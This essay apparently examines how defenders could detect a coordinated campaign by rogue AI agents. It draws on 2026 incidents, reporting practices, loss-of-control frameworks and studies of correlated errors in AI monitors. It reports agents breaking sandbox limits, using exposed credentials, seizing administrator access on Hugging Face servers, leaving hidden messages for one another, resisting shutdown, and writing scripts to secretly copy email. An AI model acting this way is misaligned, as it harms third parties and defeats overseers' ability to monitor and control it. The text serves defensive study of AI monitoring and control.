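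On 9 November CISA released a new form for reporting cyberattacks, which asks victims to describe them in the standard terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), this should help analysts notice when attacks on different organisations belong to one campaign. The form takes about 30 minutes and is voluntary for most organisations. It comes closest to what defenders would need against a coordinated AI threat. But its categories, such as malware and insider threats, describe how an attack worked, and unconnected agents from several companies could use the same common techniques.

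The definitions in the federal practices could also lead companies to report one campaign as separate incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent's actions as "instructed" if they result from an adversary's prompt injection, meaning text that hijacks an agent by giving it new instructions. If a rogue agent at one company hijacked an agent at another this way, the first company would have a control incident to report to the centres at NIST and the NSA, but the second might have only an ordinary cyberattack to report to CISA. The link between the two incidents, which is the evidence of coordination, might not appear in either report.

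Voluntary reporting makes links between incidents harder to find because an analyst needs at least two reports to compare. Suppose a campaign affects five companies and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting what it saw. The chance of getting two or more reports is only about 8%. If each company has a 50% chance of reporting, that rises to about 81%.

Ten times as many incident reports produce about a hundred times as many false links, because an analyst looking for coordination compares each report with every other. For n reports there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs to compare, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 reports. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 looks similar by chance, about 50 of those pairs will suggest a campaign that does not exist. With 10,000 reports, about 5,000 pairs will. This makes the base-rate problem worse for anyone looking for coordination than for anyone judging incidents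 one by one.

More precise reports would reduce these chance matches. Participants in NIST's workshop asked for common formats and consistent terms. Eurasia Review proposes a record of near misses that countries could compare, listing the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A TechRadar contributor from Mitiga proposes that companies keep a baseline of agents' behaviour in the systems where they act, using logs that the agents cannot alter. His firm sells security products, but these records would give analysts a second account to compare with the developer's. Analysts would still need to know which model was involved and how its developer had set it up, which companies seldom disclose in full.

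## How a coordinated AI threat would differ from the historical cases

Reporting schemes can gather scattered evidence of a coordinated AI campaign, but someone still has to recognise what it means. The historical cases are an imperfect guide to how well people would do this, because AI agents differ from spies, viruses and armies. Five differences matter most for warning: how closely the threat resembles routine incidents, whether it adapts to its opponents, how long a record of normal behaviour stays valid, how quickly harm follows the first signs, and whether machines read most of the evidence.

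### The same models in small and large incidents

Experience with thieves did little to prepare companies for spies, partly because thieves and spies are different people with different aims. Rogue AI activity may differ from crime in this respect, because the same models could cause both the constant minor incidents and a coordinated threat.

The attack on Hugging Face supports this. According to OpenAI, several elements of the attack had already appeared in minor incidents in May. On 8 May, an agent could not open online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break out through the internal software store. On 13 May, an agent searching for a missing file guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and tried a user's credentials that were already exposed online. An analyst who investigated both incidents would have known why the agents broke their limits, how they tried to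 get out and which company might have what they wanted. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but ordinary burglaries rarely reveal this much about a future espionage campaign.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a larger threat to resemble the July attack. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his September warning that a more capable swarm with similar faults could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a persistent botnet. If he is right about the resemblance, defenders have already seen a weaker version of the threat they need to detect.

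But a close resemblance also makes the two harder to tell apart. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts AI systems that resist human control by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A "nuisance rogue" in this scheme resists shutdown or tries to preserve itself but lacks the capability or access to be hard to contain. The most dangerous systems may behave the same way, so an analyst who looked only at behaviour could confuse them with nuisance rogues.

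Defenders may also give low priority to the signs that matter most for warning. According to a Reuters investigation described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. OpenAI told ITPro that it ranks cases for review by their impact on third parties and considers spam-like activity less severe. That is a sensible way to help victims quickly, but hidden messages between agents are a sign of coordination even when they do little harm. The resemblance therefore supports the sharpening view only if investigators study what the agents were doing in small incidents as well as the damage.

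### An adversary that learns

Unlike a storm, an adversary can adapt to how people responded to earlier incidents. If incidents are constant, it can watch which ones draw a response. It could learn little from seeing three incidents of one kind go unanswered, but if it saw 300 and none drew a response, it could be 95% confident that defenders respond to no more than about 1% of them. An army that wants to get its opponent used to false alarms has to stage them itself, whereas a coordinated group of agents could learn from incidents that other agents caused.

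It is uncertain whether today's agents could work out what responders notice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models improve when they play a complex board game repeatedly. But agents don't have to learn individually if they leave one another notes, and OpenAI's agents soon found a new way to leave notes in the rebuilt software store. Getting around that obstacle doesn't show that they could work out what responders notice, and nothing published suggests that they studied the responders.

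Whether the threat adapts also determines how people should respond. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, people lose control because of how systems interact or how much society depends on them. For example, many agents might react to one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control.

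For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like the rule that halts American stock trading during a crash. They work because the harmful activity stops once the systems are disconnected. An adversary would work against the cut-off, so for adversarial cases he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. Officials would authorise each one deliberately and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. If they lifted the measures sooner, they would face the same threat again.

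OpenAI's response in early July was closer to a circuit breaker, and agents were back on the internet a day after the evaluations resumed. The attack is hard to place in Gruetzemacher's scheme because the agents were pursuing a test score rather than power and nobody had planned their cooperation, yet they worked around barriers. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap and that his framework does not include a way to tell the types apart when detecting an incident.

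This gap matters more if rogue activity is constant. Most everyday incidents would probably be accidents, and responders would learn that a quick reset fixes them. The same habit would be dangerous against an adversary that could adapt to it. This supports the view that constant incidents would weaken warning, although there is still little evidence that AI agents learn from defenders' responses.

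### Baselines that expire

Influenza laboratories can compare this winter's viruses with those of many earlier winters. Defenders against rogue agents may have only weeks of comparable records, because developers release new models so often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led it between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. A security team might need 90 days of records to learn how agents running on a new model normally behave. Only two of the 17 models led for that long, though the latest lead had not yet ended.

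Baselines stay useful for longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Many companies also keep using a model after it loses the lead, so records of its behaviour stay useful to them.

But behaviour can change without a new leading model. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections. If so, even a change meant to make models safer can put a baseline out of date.

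Simple counts of incidents are a weak way to detect a coordinated AI threat. Hindustan Times reports that the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the totals are about 339 and 315. Chance alone would make two counts of that size differ by more than 25 about a third of the time, so the difference of 24 is not good evidence of a rise. A coordinated campaign that added one incident a day would be just as hard to detect from such a count.

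Defenders' knowledge of normal AI behavior goes out of date as new models arrive. This weakens the best argument that constant incidents would improve warning, which is that years of them would show defenders what is normal. Fixed rules, such as a ban on messages between isolated agents, should stay useful longer because a monitor can enforce them from the day a new model arrives.

### Weeks of signs, then hours of damage

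The Hugging Face attack developed slowly at first and then very quickly. These intervals come mainly from OpenAI's reconstruction.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about agents scanning OpenAI's network, 27 June | Agents extract credentials from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 14 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Agents extract those credentials, 11 July | 3 days |
| Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face machine | Agents have administrator access to several clusters of machines | Under 13 hours |
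| Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | About a day |
| Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the research model's family, 29 July | 10 days |

OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the first harm to Hugging Face, which was ample time for staff to discuss the alert and pass it up to senior managers. The warning failed at that stage because staff had not recognised what they were looking at. Once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, there was much less time to respond. They gained administrator access in less than a day over a weekend, and the company cut them off on Monday.

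Thirteen hours is 26 times OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert, so people could still have acted during the attack if they had recognised it. Containing the agents took longer than identifying them. OpenAI stopped the evaluations soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert, but it also had to search for other running versions of the same model family, and it found one more version nine days after linking its agents to the attack.

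A coordinated AI attack might be faster than the historical cases. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen too quickly for people to decide how to respond, which is a reason to prefer automatic circuit breakers. But constant incidents might trip the breakers so often that managers would want to make them less sensitive.

The most severe measures usually cannot safely be automatic. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He would require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and he doubts that anyone could reach that confidence quickly. Constant incidents would help with this if they led to funding for responders who work at weekends, but would hurt if they led officials to expect each new emergency to be minor.

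### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Software doesn't get tired, so automated monitoring should avoid one cause of the dulling effect. It can also carry out searches too large for people to do practically. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after the July attack. At ten minutes each, this would have taken one person about 13 working years.

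The review was quick but incomplete. ITPro quotes Anthropic as admitting that it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts and that they missed a set in which the model had internet access. That set included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. It's unclear whether the agents misread the transcripts or never looked at them.

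A second AI monitor would help if it made different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

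Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A security team that buys the two best monitors on the market may therefore find that they miss the same problems. The researchers also used some models to grade others. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Similarly, a monitor might approve a rogue agent's flawed reasoning because the monitor would make the same error.

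*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even closer match in forecasting. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, predicted the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

To see what such a correlation would mean for monitoring, suppose that two monitors each miss a share m of coordinated campaigns and that their misses have a correlation of r. The chance that both miss the same campaign is

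P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

If two monitors each miss 20% of campaigns and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of campaigns. If their misses have a correlation of 0.77, both miss about 16%, so the second monitor adds very little. At a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range for human forecasters, both miss about 7%.

The same problem could affect many organisations at once. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. A campaign that one company's monitor misses might likewise get past most other companies' monitors.

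These studies probably overstate how far monitors would share blind spots. Forecasters tend to be wrong together when an event surprises everyone, however differently they think. Some exam questions may have mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate models appear to share an error. In the hiring simulation, some applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and competent employers would agree to reject them. None of the studies tested monitors on the records of AI agents, so nobody knows the right value of r for this purpose.

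Automation therefore supports the view that constant incidents improve warning, but more at the reading step than at the recognition step. The phishing trial at Microsoft found that human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first. A simple rule that flags forbidden contact between agents would probably fail in different ways from a language model, so pairing the two is better than using two language models.

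### Testing recognition without a real case

Nobody has confirmed an attempt by coordinated AI agents to take control from humans, so nobody can measure how often analysts would recognise one. Even with constant rogue AI incidents, analysts would learn only whether they had handled cases such as fraud correctly and, often, that an alarm had been false. They would still have no confirmed takeover attempts to show them what they had missed.

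The American technology outages of November 2026 illustrate this one-sided feedback. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a technology contact believed that "SI" could be responsible, although he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, investigations instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a problem with network capacity. From such findings, people learn that alarming theories about AI tend to be wrong, but they get no practice in recognising a case where the theory is right.

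Even if defenders recognised the only coordinated campaign they had faced, their true recognition rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The 2026 incidents were also of a kind that is easier to detect, since most began in tests, and Gruetzemacher considers incidents that begin outside a development environment far harder to detect.

Planting traces of invented campaigns can give analysts some feedback, as fake weapons in X-ray images do for airport screeners. Planted cases test sensing, reading and recognition under normal working conditions, and show how long each takes. If analysts found 30 out of 30 planted campaigns, their employer could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 90% of campaigns of that kind. The tests would need new cases as AI models changed.

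Analysts who know that their employer often plants fake campaigns might also dismiss a real one as a test, much as OpenAI's staff let the hacking evaluation continue in June. The employer could guard against this by requiring analysts to treat every case as real until someone outside the team confirms that it is a test.

Planted cases are less suitable for testing action, because a company will not shut down its data centres for a fake threat. Officials and company staff can instead work through an invented crisis in an exercise and decide who would do what. This can reveal that nobody has the authority to stop a system, or that two agencies each expect the other to act. Organisers could also give two groups the same early evidence, make the cause accidental for one and adversarial for the other, and see whether either group lifts its measures too soon. But exercises cannot test sensing or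 reading, because the organisers hand over the evidence and everyone knows that it matters. The participants also face none of the losses that make a real shutdown hard to order.

Developers could make a more realistic test from the records of May to July 2026. They could remove the names, mix the records with those of ordinary incidents and measure how soon analysts at other companies noticed that agents were working together. The behaviour would be real, although it would come from a single case in which the agents made little effort to hide their plans from people. Developers would have to run the test soon, because future AI monitors are likely to be trained on the published accounts and might recognise the case.
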